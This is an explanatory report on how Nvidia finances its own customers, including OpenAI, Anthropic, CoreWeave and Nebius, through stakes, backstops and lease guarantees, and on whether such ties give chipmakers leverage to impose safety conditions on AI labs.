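# Chipmakers that own or finance AI labs: conflict of interest and leverage over safety

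## What does it mean for a chipmaker to finance its own customers?

A chipmaker finances its own customers when it gives the companies that buy its processors money, credit or guarantees that help them pay. This is called vendor financing, and it exists in many industries. A car manufacturer does it when it lends a buyer the price of the car. Among makers of AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, the practice grew very large in 2025 and 2026. Nvidia, the biggest of these chipmakers, held about $110 billion of shares in other companies by late October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Not all of those companies buy its chips, but the portfolio includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s web of AI bets*. Nvidia therefore supplies a scarce input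 to AI developers and also gains or loses money as the value of those developers changes.

### Who sells the chips, who buys them, and who is short of money

Nvidia dominates the market. AMD sells the best-known alternative, and Google designs its own processors with help from Broadcom. For the three months to October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from products for data centres, the buildings full of servers where AI models run.

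The largest buyers are cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which rent out computing power and use much of it themselves. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, buy some chips directly and rent computing power from both kinds of cloud company. Large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's sales in the quarter, and a mixed category of AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

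Those figures show who placed the order, but a chip ordered by a cloud company may run a lab's models for years. In its filing for the quarter to July 26, Nvidia (2026) lists AI model makers both among its direct customers and among those that get its products through another company. A forecast from August gives a better idea of the labs' weight. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer and since November 2026 also its interim chief executive, expected them to bring in about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*).

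A lab has to pay for computing power before the model it trains earns anything, and it has to commit years ahead because data centres take years to build. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, another cloud company, comes to $300 billion over five years, but *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) classes it as a reported contract with undisclosed terms, so the figure is only a rough guide. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that frontier labs are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars to get going, whereas earlier ones needed millions.

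Shareholders can supply part of such sums. Lenders and landlords are harder to persuade, since a data-centre lease can run for 20 years, longer than any of these labs has existed. Nvidia wrote in its filing that neoclouds and AI model makers currently lack investment-grade financing, which is credit on the terms given to borrowers thought unlikely to default. Start-ups that finance data centres have often had to borrow at rates as high as 15%, against 6% to 9% for a company like Microsoft, according to *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025). On a $10 billion loan, that is $1.5 billion of interest a year instead of $600 million to $900 million. With Nvidia behind them, OpenAI and CoreWeave could borrow at rates closer to Microsoft's. Jay Goldberg, an analyst quoted by Kahn, compares the arrangement to asking one's parents to co-sign a mortgage.

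Nvidia has its own reasons to co-sign. It warned investors that customers without access to capital may delay or shrink their projects, which would slow its sales. Michael Cusumano, a management professor at MIT, told The Straits Times that the other uses for Nvidia's profits are less attractive. If Nvidia ran its own data centres, he said, it would compete with its biggest customers and might provoke antitrust complaints.

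### The instruments

The table lists the main ways a chipmaker can finance a customer. The figures are invented and leave out fees and taxes.

| Instrument | Example | If the customer thrives | If the customer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minority stake**: a shareholding too small to control the company by votes | The chipmaker pays $1 billion for 5% of a lab worth $20 billion | The lab's value triples and the stake is worth $3 billion | The chipmaker loses its $1 billion |
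| **Warrant**: a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, often once the parties reach agreed milestones | The chipmaker may buy 10 million shares at $10 each | The shares reach $50 and the chipmaker gains $400 million | The warrant lapses, and the chipmaker loses only what it gave for it |
| **Backstop**: a promise to buy or pay for capacity that no other customer takes | The chipmaker promises that a neocloud will earn at least $600 million a year from a data centre | Other customers rent $800 million of capacity and the chipmaker pays nothing | Other customers rent $450 million and the chipmaker pays $150 million |
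| **Lease guarantee**: a promise to pay a tenant's rent if the tenant defaults | A lab owes $100 million of rent a year for ten years, and the chipmaker guarantees up to $400 million | The lab pays its rent and the chipmaker pays nothing | The lab defaults with $700 million still to pay. The chipmaker owes up to $400 million and the landlord bears the rest unless it finds a new tenant |
| **Residual value guaranty**: a promise to pay the shortfall if a leased asset recovers less than an agreed minimum after the tenant defaults | The agreed minimum for a hall of servers is $300 million | The tenant keeps paying and nobody calls on the promise | The servers fetch $220 million and the chipmaker pays $80 million |
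| **Equity paid out as chips are deployed** | The chipmaker promises to buy $10 billion of shares, $1 billion for each gigawatt of computing capacity that the lab switches on | The lab builds ten gigawatts. The chipmaker has paid $10 billion, owns the shares and has sold the chips | The lab stops at three gigawatts. The chipmaker may lose $3 billion and keeps the other $7 billion |

Every row in the table involves a sale of chips, and the chipmaker usually keeps that money even if the customer collapses a year later. The customer's other shareholders also gain when it thrives, since cheaper credit lets it grow faster. Lenders and landlords face less risk because the chipmaker's shareholders bear part of the loss if the customer defaults.

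When a chipmaker buys a stake in a customer, it puts its cash at risk immediately, whereas an ordinary warrant lets it defer most of the payment. The holder of a pre-funded warrant pays nearly the whole price at the outset and a token sum when it takes the shares, so the risk is close to that of a stake. Nvidia's 9.3% of Nebius consists of ordinary shares and a pre-funded warrant, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A chipmaker may also reward a customer's large orders with warrants to buy the chipmaker's own shares cheaply, so the customer profits when the chipmaker does well.

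Backstops have become more elaborate. In its older deal with CoreWeave, Nvidia simply promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that nobody else wanted. Under agreements it introduced in 2026, which typically last six years, a neocloud can take capacity back from Nvidia and sell it to other customers at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's obligation. Nvidia also takes a cut of the rent above the guaranteed minimum. If that cut were 20% in the table's example, Nvidia would earn another $40 million in the good year, when rent is $800 million. "We get paid twice," Kress told investors, meaning once for the hardware and again through the rent.

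Guarantees can grow so large partly because they need no cash at the start. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments connected with OpenAI's leases at a site in Ohio. In return, the site will host almost only Nvidia equipment. Residual value guarantees are newer and smaller. Nvidia has said it may offer limited support of this kind for some projects that outside investors pay for.

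A chipmaker ties its investment most closely to its sales when it buys equity in a customer as the customer deploys its chips. Nvidia planned to do this in September 2025, when it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but the plan had stalled by February 2026. NewStreet Research, a Wall Street firm cited by Kahn, estimated that each $10 billion invested would bring Nvidia $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. Critics call such deals circular financing because the supplier's money returns to it as sales. By this estimate, the financing would be only partly circular, since $25 billion of the $35 billion would have to come from someone other than Nvidia, and the sales that depend on the investment could be several times its size.

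### Safety conditions and other ways to restrict a customer

A safety condition is a requirement about how a buyer develops, tests, secures or releases an AI system, which the buyer must meet to receive chips or money. For example, before a large training run, a lab might have to let an independent organisation test its newest model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The supplier would release the chips for the run once it had the results.

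A contract could also set a security standard for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the lab's permission or its safeguards. The standard could limit how many employees can access the files and require a yearly break-in test by an outside firm.

Incident reporting is a lighter demand. The lab would have to tell its financier, or a public authority, within perhaps 72 hours if a model acted outside its permitted limits or someone stole the weights. Reporting would not stop anything by itself, but it would give the financier or authority the information it needs to act.

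These deals already come with conditions. NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'* reported that Kress said in November 2026 that customers without investment-grade credit would need to show firm buyers for the computing power they planned to sell. The Ohio agreement specifies whose equipment the site will host. These commercial terms protect the supplier's money or market share, whereas a safety condition would use the same kind of contract term to protect people outside the contract.

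A supplier that wants to restrain a customer also has blunter tools. It can refuse to sell, but that does not affect the chips the customer already has. Refusal may also achieve little against a lab, which can rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company or use Google's processors. To make refusal effective, the supplier would have to bind its other customers to it too. The supplier can instead delay delivery, which costs less and is easy to reverse. But when Nvidia cannot meet all the demand, outsiders would struggle to tell a delay on safety grounds from an ordinary shortage, and a lab that does not know why its chips are late has no reason to change its conduct. The supplier can also attach terms, which lets the sale go ahead while specifying exactly what the customer must do. Somebody then has to check compliance, and the contract needs a remedy that the supplier would really use.

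### Two rival claims

According to one view, a supplier that has invested in a lab will not use any of these tools to restrain it, because the supplier profits from the lab's growth. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the economic argument behind this view, though about cloud companies that invest in labs. An ordinary venture investor presses a start-up to spend less on computing. If the investor also sells the computing, the paper argues, that discipline "disappears entirely", because heavy spending is revenue for the investor and helps to justify a higher valuation at the next round.

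The paper is about thrift, so applying it to safety is an inference, though a short one. If a lab halts a training run for two months to deal with a safety problem, it may need fewer new chips that year, its next product will come later, and investors may value it lower. A supplier with a stake in the lab can then lose on both the chip sale and the shares. In an interview with Osmonbekov (2026) for *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, equity analyst James Kisner calls Nvidia "double exposed" to a fall in AI spending for the same reason, and sees "all kinds of incentives for them to fuel the fire".

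A chipmaker that guarantees its customers' obligations has a reason to want them to be cautious, because it must pay if they overreach and default. Nvidia's closer scrutiny of its customers in late 2026 fits this. But that scrutiny was about credit, and a lab can be very likely to pay its debts even if its models are dangerous.

The opposing view is that an owner or guarantor has standing, information and bargaining power that a mere seller lacks. A shareholder can question management as a part-owner, and a guarantor is a party to the lab's most important contracts. Both can also learn more than a seller, which may see little beyond the order and the payment. Kress told analysts that Nvidia looks "very deeply" at a company and its plans before helping to finance a data centre. A guarantor has bargaining power because a lab that would otherwise borrow at 15% stands to lose hundreds of millions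 of dollars a year if the guarantor withdraws. On this view, the guarantor also has a motive to prevent a disaster, since it could have to pay the rent if a government closed the lab in response.

A seller of scarce chips already has some power over its customers because they want the next shipment, so it is unclear how much a stake adds. A financier's power is also greatest before it signs. Afterwards, a chipmaker that has guaranteed a customer's obligations might cause a default it would have to pay for if it cut off that customer's chips.

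Financial interest and control are different, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same. Financial interest is a share in a company's gains and losses. Control is the power to influence its decisions, and it can be larger or smaller than the financial interest. Nvidia gains about $9.30 for every $100 rise in Nebius's market value, but *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes the holding as passive, and the part held as a warrant normally carries no vote until it is converted into shares. A bank earns fixed interest on a loan and has no share in the borrower's growth, but a covenant (a promise in the loan contract that gives the bank remedies if the borrower breaks it) may let the bank block new borrowing or demand repayment. A lease guarantor with no shares bears losses but gains nothing when the customer's value rises, and it has only the control that its contract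 provides.

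## What has Nvidia put into the companies that buy its chips?

On October 25, 2026, Nvidia held $109.7 billion of shares and similar securities in other companies. Of this, $44.2 billion was in listed companies and $65.5 billion in private ones, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The total had roughly tripled since January. Nvidia has also promised to buy more shares, signed leases that it plans to transfer to others, and guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations.

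Only part of this investment goes to customers. Nvidia also invests in companies that supply it or work with it, such as the chipmaker Intel. Kress told analysts in November that helping suppliers expand was "a very great use of our capital", Osmonbekov reports. In the notes to its July accounts, Nvidia separates listed from private holdings but does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot work out exactly how much went to customers. For frontier labs alone, Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia had publicised nearly $50 billion of investments by August.

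### Money paid, money promised and money at risk

The table separates what Nvidia has already spent from what it may have to spend later.

| Type | Amount | When Nvidia has to pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid**: shares and similar holdings | $93.9 billion on July 26, $109.7 billion on October 25 | It has already paid, and the holdings can lose value |
| **Promised**: further share purchases | $25 billion on July 26 | When the agreed conditions are met |
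| **Promised**: data-centre leases that Nvidia signed for others to take over | $20 billion on July 26 | When a building is ready and nobody has taken over the lease |
| **Contingent**: agreements to rent neoclouds' capacity | $36 billion on July 26, $32 billion on October 25 | When other customers do not rent the capacity |
| **Contingent**: guarantees | $108.5 billion in August, $118 billion on October 25 | When a customer defaults on the payments covered |

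The latest figures in each row add up to about $305 billion, but that sum means little. It probably counts some money twice, because Nvidia had completed some of the promised share purchases by October. It also includes what Nvidia would owe on its guarantees if every customer defaulted at the worst possible moment.

Nvidia's own total for July was $99 billion because it also counted $5 billion of shares that it recorded under another heading and could not sell before December 2027. By that measure, its holdings grew by $59 billion between January and July. Accounts filed in August show that Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares and sold $7.2 billion. The rest of the growth came from gains of $23.7 billion, mostly on paper.

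These gains depend partly on how Nvidia values its shares in private companies, which have no market price. It records the shares at cost, then adjusts their value when the same company sells comparable shares at a new price or when they appear to have lost value. If a lab raises money at twice its previous valuation, Nvidia can therefore report a large profit without receiving any cash. Gains on shares made up about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the six months to July. In the next quarter they fell to $1.8 billion, after accounting for a $1 billion loss on private holdings.

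Nvidia could not sell all of these shares quickly. In July, $36.9 billion of its listed holdings were under short-term lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set period.

Nvidia expected to pay $18 billion of the $25 billion in promised share purchases by the end of January 2027. The money would go to AI model makers, companies that finance data centres and other private businesses. The $20 billion of leases last about fifteen years. Nvidia signed them to secure sites that it expects to pass on to other companies. If it is slow to find those companies, it pays the rent itself.

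The guarantees are the largest item, but Nvidia said it had made no payments on any of them, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's leases in Ohio takes effect one building at a time, and Nvidia expects the first to be ready in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Any loss of the full amount would therefore be some years away.

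Nvidia's guarantees outside Ohio grew from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion by October. The July guarantees covered neoclouds' lease payments, and the neoclouds had placed $712 million in escrow, where a third party held it as security. Hardware may explain part of the increase, because Nvidia's July filing listed only guarantees for land, power and buildings, while its November statement also mentioned financing for hardware.

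Nvidia also gives its stronger customers credit, delivering chips before they pay. It usually expects payment soon after delivery, but some customers with investment-grade credit get between 90 days and a year. In July, customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion, up from $38.5 billion in January, and it attributed the increase partly to these longer terms. Much of what they owe is ordinary business credit.

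### What is known about each company

Most public information about individual stakes comes from the companies' announcements and press reports. The amounts below are the figures given at the time, and the holdings may now be worth much more or less.

| Company | Shares | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | $30 billion, announced in February 2026 | Guarantees of up to $105 billion on leases in Ohio, August 2026 |
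| **Anthropic** | Up to $10 billion, announced in November 2025 | |
| **xAI**, part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Part of a $20 billion funding round completed in January 2026; press reports put Nvidia's share at up to $2 billion | |
| **CoreWeave** | About 47 million shares after a $2 billion purchase in January 2026 | Promise to buy unsold capacity, initially worth $6.3 billion, September 2025 |
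| **Nebius** | 9.3%, including a pre-funded warrant, in 2026 | |
| **Mistral**, a French lab | Part of a €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025; amount undisclosed | |
| **Safe Superintelligence**, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever | Amount undisclosed; Reuters reported the investment in April 2025 | |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI account for up to $42 billion of these announced purchases, which is most of Fortune's $50 billion. Nvidia may have paid less than that so far, because a company can announce an investment long before it pays all of it. Nvidia does not publish how much it has paid each lab, so the table cannot show how the $25 billion of outstanding share purchases is divided among them.

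Nvidia also acquires warrants. In the quarter to July, it received three- to five-year warrants on $4.8 billion of shares in listed companies, which it did not name. It valued the warrants at $824 million.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency-mining business and became one of the largest neoclouds. Nvidia sells it chips, owns some of its shares, rents computing power from it and has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

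In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each. CoreWeave planned to build more than five gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of one gigawatt at $50 billion or more, so the $2 billion would pay for less than 1% of the plan. Nvidia's support probably helps CoreWeave more by reassuring lenders than by providing cash.

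The purchase raised Nvidia's CoreWeave holding from about 24 million shares to about 47 million. At $87.20 a share, the holding was worth $4.1 billion. If the shares became worthless, Nvidia would lose about as much as it earned in six days of the October quarter.

Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity runs until April 2032. If Nvidia had to spend the full $6.3 billion in equal instalments, it would pay roughly $950 million a year. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose CoreWeave equips a data centre with $3 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the promise covers capacity worth $1 billion a year.

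1. CoreWeave borrows to pay for the hardware. Lenders are more willing to provide the money because Nvidia has promised the data centre a minimum income.
2. Nvidia delivers the hardware and receives $3 billion. At its usual gross margin of about 75%, it makes a gross profit of $2.25 billion.
3. Demand disappoints, and other customers rent only $700 million of capacity in the first year.
4. Nvidia pays CoreWeave $300 million for the rest and can use the spare machines.
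5. CoreWeave receives the full $1 billion and can keep paying its lenders.

If demand stayed at that level for six years, Nvidia would pay $1.8 billion, less than its gross profit on the hardware. If no other customer rented anything, Nvidia's payments would exceed that profit early in the third year.

Nvidia gets some value from the payments, because it needs computing power for its own research. In July it had $29 billion of cloud services on order for this purpose. If the spare CoreWeave machines replace some that Nvidia would have rented anyway, that part of the bill adds nothing to its costs. In a slump, though, many neoclouds would have spare machines at once. Nvidia warned in its filing that it might be unable to use all the capacity covered by its newer agreements with neoclouds, or to find others to take it.

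Kress told analysts in November that support of the kind promised to CoreWeave takes effect only if the partner can build and deliver the computing infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The neocloud and its lenders therefore still bear the risk of a late or unfinished data centre.

Nvidia may gain less than the example suggests, because it has had trouble meeting demand. If another buyer would have taken the same hardware, Nvidia would have made the $2.25 billion without any promise to CoreWeave. In that case the benefit is mostly strategic, because neoclouds generally don't design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, as Google and Amazon do. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, calls neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on large customers that will not switch to their own chips.

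If demand slumped, Nvidia would have to pay for CoreWeave's unused capacity while its CoreWeave shares lost value. CoreWeave would also have little reason to order more chips.

### The $36 billion of cloud backstops

Press reports put Nvidia's backstops for neoclouds at about $36 billion. This matches the amount listed in Nvidia's July accounts as "AI cloud agreements", its name for the newer, more flexible backstops. According to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026), none of it falls due before fiscal year 2028, which begins in early 2027. Nvidia could owe $6 billion that year, $8 billion the next, and the remaining $22 billion over later years.

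The total had fallen to $32 billion by October. It drops both when other customers rent the capacity and when Nvidia uses it, so the fall does not prove that neoclouds found more customers.

The $36 billion excludes the $3.5 billion of lease guarantees for neoclouds and the $20 billion of leases that Nvidia intends to pass on. It probably also excludes the $6.3 billion promised to CoreWeave, because Nvidia made that promise in 2025 and introduced the newer agreements in 2026. The CoreWeave money may be part of the $29 billion of cloud services that Nvidia has ordered for its own use, but Nvidia does not break that figure down by supplier.

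Another figure in the press is easy to confuse with the backstops. ABC Color reports that Nvidia's commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the October quarter, and describes them as infrastructure for Nvidia's own research. But the commitments in the July accounts add up to $74 billion only if the $20 billion of leases meant for other companies is included, so the total covers both Nvidia's own needs and help for its customers.

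### Who depends on whom

A few companies buy a large share of Nvidia's products. In the six months to July, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue. Five direct customers together owed it about $44 billion, or 70% of all the money its customers owed.

Those percentages are for direct customers, meaning the companies that place the orders. A direct customer is often a manufacturer that builds servers for someone else. Companies based in Taiwan, where many of these manufacturers have their headquarters, accounted for 28% of Nvidia's revenue in the July quarter. A manufacturer's servers could go to Microsoft, CoreWeave or a lab, and Nvidia does not publish a breakdown by final user.

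Nvidia estimates in the filing that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from "one AI research and deployment company" buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, but Nvidia doesn't name the company or give an amount.

It is also hard to tell how much Nvidia depends on the largest cloud companies. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Kress said in August that about half of Nvidia's data-centre business came from other customers. That share was 45% in the July quarter, according to the accounts. Nvidia (2026) told investors on its August earnings call that this category includes neoclouds, but large cloud companies also rent capacity from neoclouds. If Microsoft rents Nvidia machines from a neocloud, Nvidia records the sale of those machines under other customers. Nvidia therefore depends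 on large cloud companies more than the official split suggests.

Nvidia depends much less on the value of its shareholdings than on continuing to sell chips. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the October quarter. If every company it had invested in became worthless, Nvidia could earn back the $109.7 billion in about five months at that rate. The loss would be heavy, but Nvidia could survive it. A neocloud that could no longer get Nvidia's chips or financial support could be much worse off.

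Investors seem to see neoclouds as dependent on this support. After Huang left Nvidia on about November 12, 2026, some investors feared that the company would stop supporting its partners. On November 17, Kress said that the support would continue, though Nvidia would be "disciplined and selective". In overnight trading, Nebius and IREN, another neocloud, rose more than 10% and CoreWeave rose 9%, while several large chip companies gained 2.7% to 4.7%. Nvidia had also published strong results, so Kress's promise cannot explain the whole rise, but the larger gains for neoclouds suggest that investors welcomed continued support.

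Kress was in charge only briefly. Nvidia announced on November 23 that it had reinstated Huang as chief executive. The board's vote was unanimous and came days after its chair had said the board did not intend to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Huang built up the policy of investing widely in customers and suppliers, so the more selective approach that Kress described may not last.

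Some customers need none of this money. Nvidia expects large cloud companies and other businesses with investment-grade credit to secure their own land, power and buildings. Meta, for instance, develops AI models but can pay for data centres with its advertising income. It still needs chips, and demand has exceeded Nvidia's supply. Nvidia does not publish how it allocates scarce chips, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies it owns shares in get them sooner than Meta.

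### Bringing in outside money

Nvidia has begun looking for other investors to carry more of the cost. In August 2026 it signed preliminary agreements with several financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time. Fortune names Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and KKR as partners.

The $500 billion is a target for capital from financial firms, which would decide for themselves whether each project is a good risk. Nvidia has said that the preliminary agreements may never become final contracts. If they do, Nvidia may choose to guarantee part of a project's residual value.

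If investors provided the full $500 billion and Nvidia guaranteed a residual value equal to 10% of it, Nvidia would take on up to $50 billion of new contingent obligations. The 10% is illustrative, since Nvidia has not announced a general limit and says it will assess each project separately.

With outside investors, Nvidia would risk less money but might also have less say over the customer. When Nvidia guarantees a lease, it has to judge whether the tenant is likely to pay, and it can ask for something in return. If Blackstone or KKR financed the project, that firm would judge the tenant and would probably negotiate many of the terms.

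### The dispute over circular financing

Analyst James Kisner, who calls Nvidia "double exposed", told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say "these guys are just generating their own demand". Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October, almost as much as the $61.2 billion it spent buying back its own.

Nvidia's revenue in those nine months was about $294 billion. If companies had used every dollar Nvidia spent on their shares to order its chips, those orders would have made up about a fifth of its sales. The true fraction must be smaller, because some of the money went to suppliers and some recipients spent part of it on buildings, staff and other costs.

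That calculation is inconclusive because Nvidia's support also attracts money from lenders and other investors, which pays for more chips. Nobody outside the company can measure those extra sales, because that would require knowing which customers would have bought the chips without Nvidia's help.

According to an August report in Fortune, Nvidia defends the investments by arguing that a shortage of computing power limits these young companies' growth, rather than their technology or a lack of customers. Kress presented the investments as low-risk and potentially very profitable.

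The spending plans of the largest cloud companies partly support this defence. Nvidia said in August that it expected the top five to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Nvidia's share purchases are small compared with those sums. But part of this spending also depends on the labs, because cloud companies build data centres to serve them. If OpenAI could not pay for the capacity it had ordered, a cloud company might buy fewer Nvidia chips, even though Nvidia had never lent that company money.

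Kress's description of the investments as low-risk is harder to accept. In its filing on the day of the August call, Nvidia warned that customers it supports might fail to raise capital, complete their projects or stay solvent, and that it might have limited control over such problems. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk, so Nvidia does not necessarily expect these failures, but the warning does mean that it takes seriously the possibility that a major customer will default.

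Kisner's concern about double exposure applies even if the demand is real. Suppose AI spending falls sharply and Nvidia's shareholdings lose half their value, or about $55 billion. Suppose also that Nvidia has to pay $8 billion in one year for neoclouds' unsold capacity and the full $13 billion of guarantees outside Ohio. The losses and payments would total $76 billion before tax, more than Nvidia's net income in the October quarter.

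The same slump would reduce chip sales. If revenue stayed 20% below its October level for a year, Nvidia would lose about $70 billion of gross profit at its usual margin. Losses on its investments and guarantees would roughly double that, and from 2028 a default by OpenAI on its Ohio leases could add more.

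## How did Nvidia's OpenAI deal change from a $100 billion plan to shares and a lease guarantee?

Nvidia changed how it supported OpenAI twice in less than a year. In September 2025 it planned to buy shares in stages as OpenAI built data centres. In early 2026 it settled on a smaller share purchase, and in August it promised to cover part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio if OpenAI could not pay. Under all three arrangements, Nvidia sells more chips when OpenAI builds faster, but the amount of money it risks and the rights it receives differ.

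### The September 2025 plan

The letter of intent covered at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems and up to $100 billion of investment. AI companies measure data centres by the electricity their computers can draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia would have invested about $10 billion as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt.

Suppose OpenAI had deployed only three of the five gigawatts it planned by a certain date. Nvidia would have invested $30 billion instead of $50 billion, leaving OpenAI with $20 billion less just as it was falling behind. Nvidia's sales would have been about $105 billion instead of $175 billion, at NewStreet's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt. Both companies therefore had a reason to avoid delay, whatever the cause.

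A safety problem would not necessarily have slowed chip deployment. OpenAI could have paused training a new model and kept installing chips to run the models it already sold. The pause would have cost Nvidia money only if it lasted long enough for OpenAI to delay the next data centre.

Nvidia listed the partnership among the highlights of its results in November 2025, but it was based on a letter of intent. Such a letter usually records what two companies hope to agree on and leaves either free to withdraw. Nvidia and OpenAI never completed the planned deal.

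### The $30 billion share purchase

Nvidia's purchase of $30 billion of OpenAI shares, announced in February 2026, was less than a third of the original plan. Nvidia's accounts suggest that it did not pay the whole sum at once. Between late January and late April, it added a net $17.9 billion to its holdings in private companies. It sold $7.2 billion of shares of all kinds in the six months to July. Even if all of those shares were private holdings sold by the end of April, Nvidia would have added only about $25 billion of private holdings before sales in those three months.

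Some of the rest may be among the $25 billion of share purchases that Nvidia still had to make in July. Nvidia wrote that those purchases depend on "certain contingencies" but did not list them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the money for OpenAI still depends on how fast it builds.

If investors valued OpenAI 10% lower because its data centres were a year late, a $30 billion stake would lose $3 billion in value. The delay would affect Nvidia more through its chip sales, since a single gigawatt of data centres could bring in more than ten times that amount.

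### The move to Ohio

Selling shares gave OpenAI cash but did not satisfy the lenders financing its data centres. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, as The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* notes, so the lenders wanted someone else to guarantee the lease.

Nvidia first considered a much larger guarantee. When reports in July 2026 put it at up to $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day because investors worried about circular financing, according to Fortune (2026). On August 14, The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia would initially back only half of the project to address investors' concerns about the risk to Nvidia. Three days later, Nvidia signed guarantees capped at $105 billion in total. Shareholders had limited Nvidia's support for OpenAI within weeks, though their concern was financial.

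The site is in Pike County, in southern Ohio, on and around a former uranium-enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the data centre, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. When it announced the deal, Nvidia (2026) said it would also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which will make Nvidia a part-owner alongside OpenAI, an existing investor.

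The project's planned ten gigawatts of power generation, the figure press reports often use, would support eight gigawatts of computing. Nvidia's guarantees cover 4.25 gigawatts in nine buildings, which SB Energy expects to open between 2028 and 2030. Nvidia also has an option, at its sole discretion, to support roughly another 3.75 gigawatts.

This option may give Nvidia its strongest leverage in the deal. OpenAI wants the full eight gigawatts and may also need Nvidia's credit for the second half. Nvidia can wait to see how OpenAI behaves and how well it pays before it decides, and it can ask for new terms in return.

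### What Nvidia has promised to pay

Nvidia published the terms in August in an unsigned template contract that had many passages blacked out and was attached to its filing for the July quarter. SB Energy filed the signed guarantee for the first building in November.

The contract is a residual value guaranty. It promises the landlord a minimum that reflects the cost of the data centre, its power supply and the new transmission lines. Nvidia has not published the minimum for each building, but it has said the guarantees cover only defined portions of the lease and power payments. They do not cover the chips, which account for a large part of the total project cost. The Next Web puts that total above $500 billion.

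Several things have to happen before Nvidia owes the main payment:

1. SB Energy finishes the building and shows that it is ready for use.
2. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or it fails to pay what it owes under the lease and does not correct this in the time allowed.
3. The landlord has the right to end the lease and actually intends to do so.
4. The landlord notifies Nvidia, which has a set period to check the claim. Nvidia covers certain costs during this period, but it has blacked out both the costs and the length of the period.
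5. Nvidia chooses what should happen to the lease.

Nvidia can also step in earlier. The landlord must tell Nvidia about any default by OpenAI and cannot end the lease until Nvidia has had a chance to fix it. If OpenAI missed a payment because of a temporary cash shortage, Nvidia could pay the rent and keep OpenAI in the building.

If the default continues, Nvidia has five options:

- It can take over the lease, or name another company to do so.
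- It can require the landlord to look for a new tenant.
- It can require the landlord to put the building up for sale.
- It can let the lease end.
- It can wait for up to a year while paying certain costs, and then choose one of the other options.

If Nvidia or a company it names takes over the lease, the new tenant has to pay the rent, but Nvidia does not owe the landlord a lump sum for the shortfall. This could give Nvidia unusual power, because it could choose which of its customers got a very large, finished data centre.

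Nvidia has blacked out most of the detailed terms for each option, as well as the formula for the main payment and the interest rate used in it. The contract defines a termination payment for a building that is not yet ready, but the visible text does not show who would owe it or when.

### A worked example

The example's figures are invented. Nvidia's general description of the guarantee supports the example's method, as does a news report carried by the stock-exchange operator Euronext, according to which Nvidia would cover a shortfall below a guaranteed minimum.

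Suppose OpenAI leases a finished building with a guaranteed minimum of $20 billion.

1. OpenAI becomes insolvent and stops paying rent.
2. The landlord notifies Nvidia that it intends to end the lease. Nvidia checks the claim and asks the landlord to find a new tenant.
3. Demand for data centres is weak, and the new lease is worth only $14 billion to the landlord.
4. Nvidia pays the landlord the missing $6 billion.
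5. Nvidia asks OpenAI to repay the $6 billion, as OpenAI has promised to reimburse it for certain losses.

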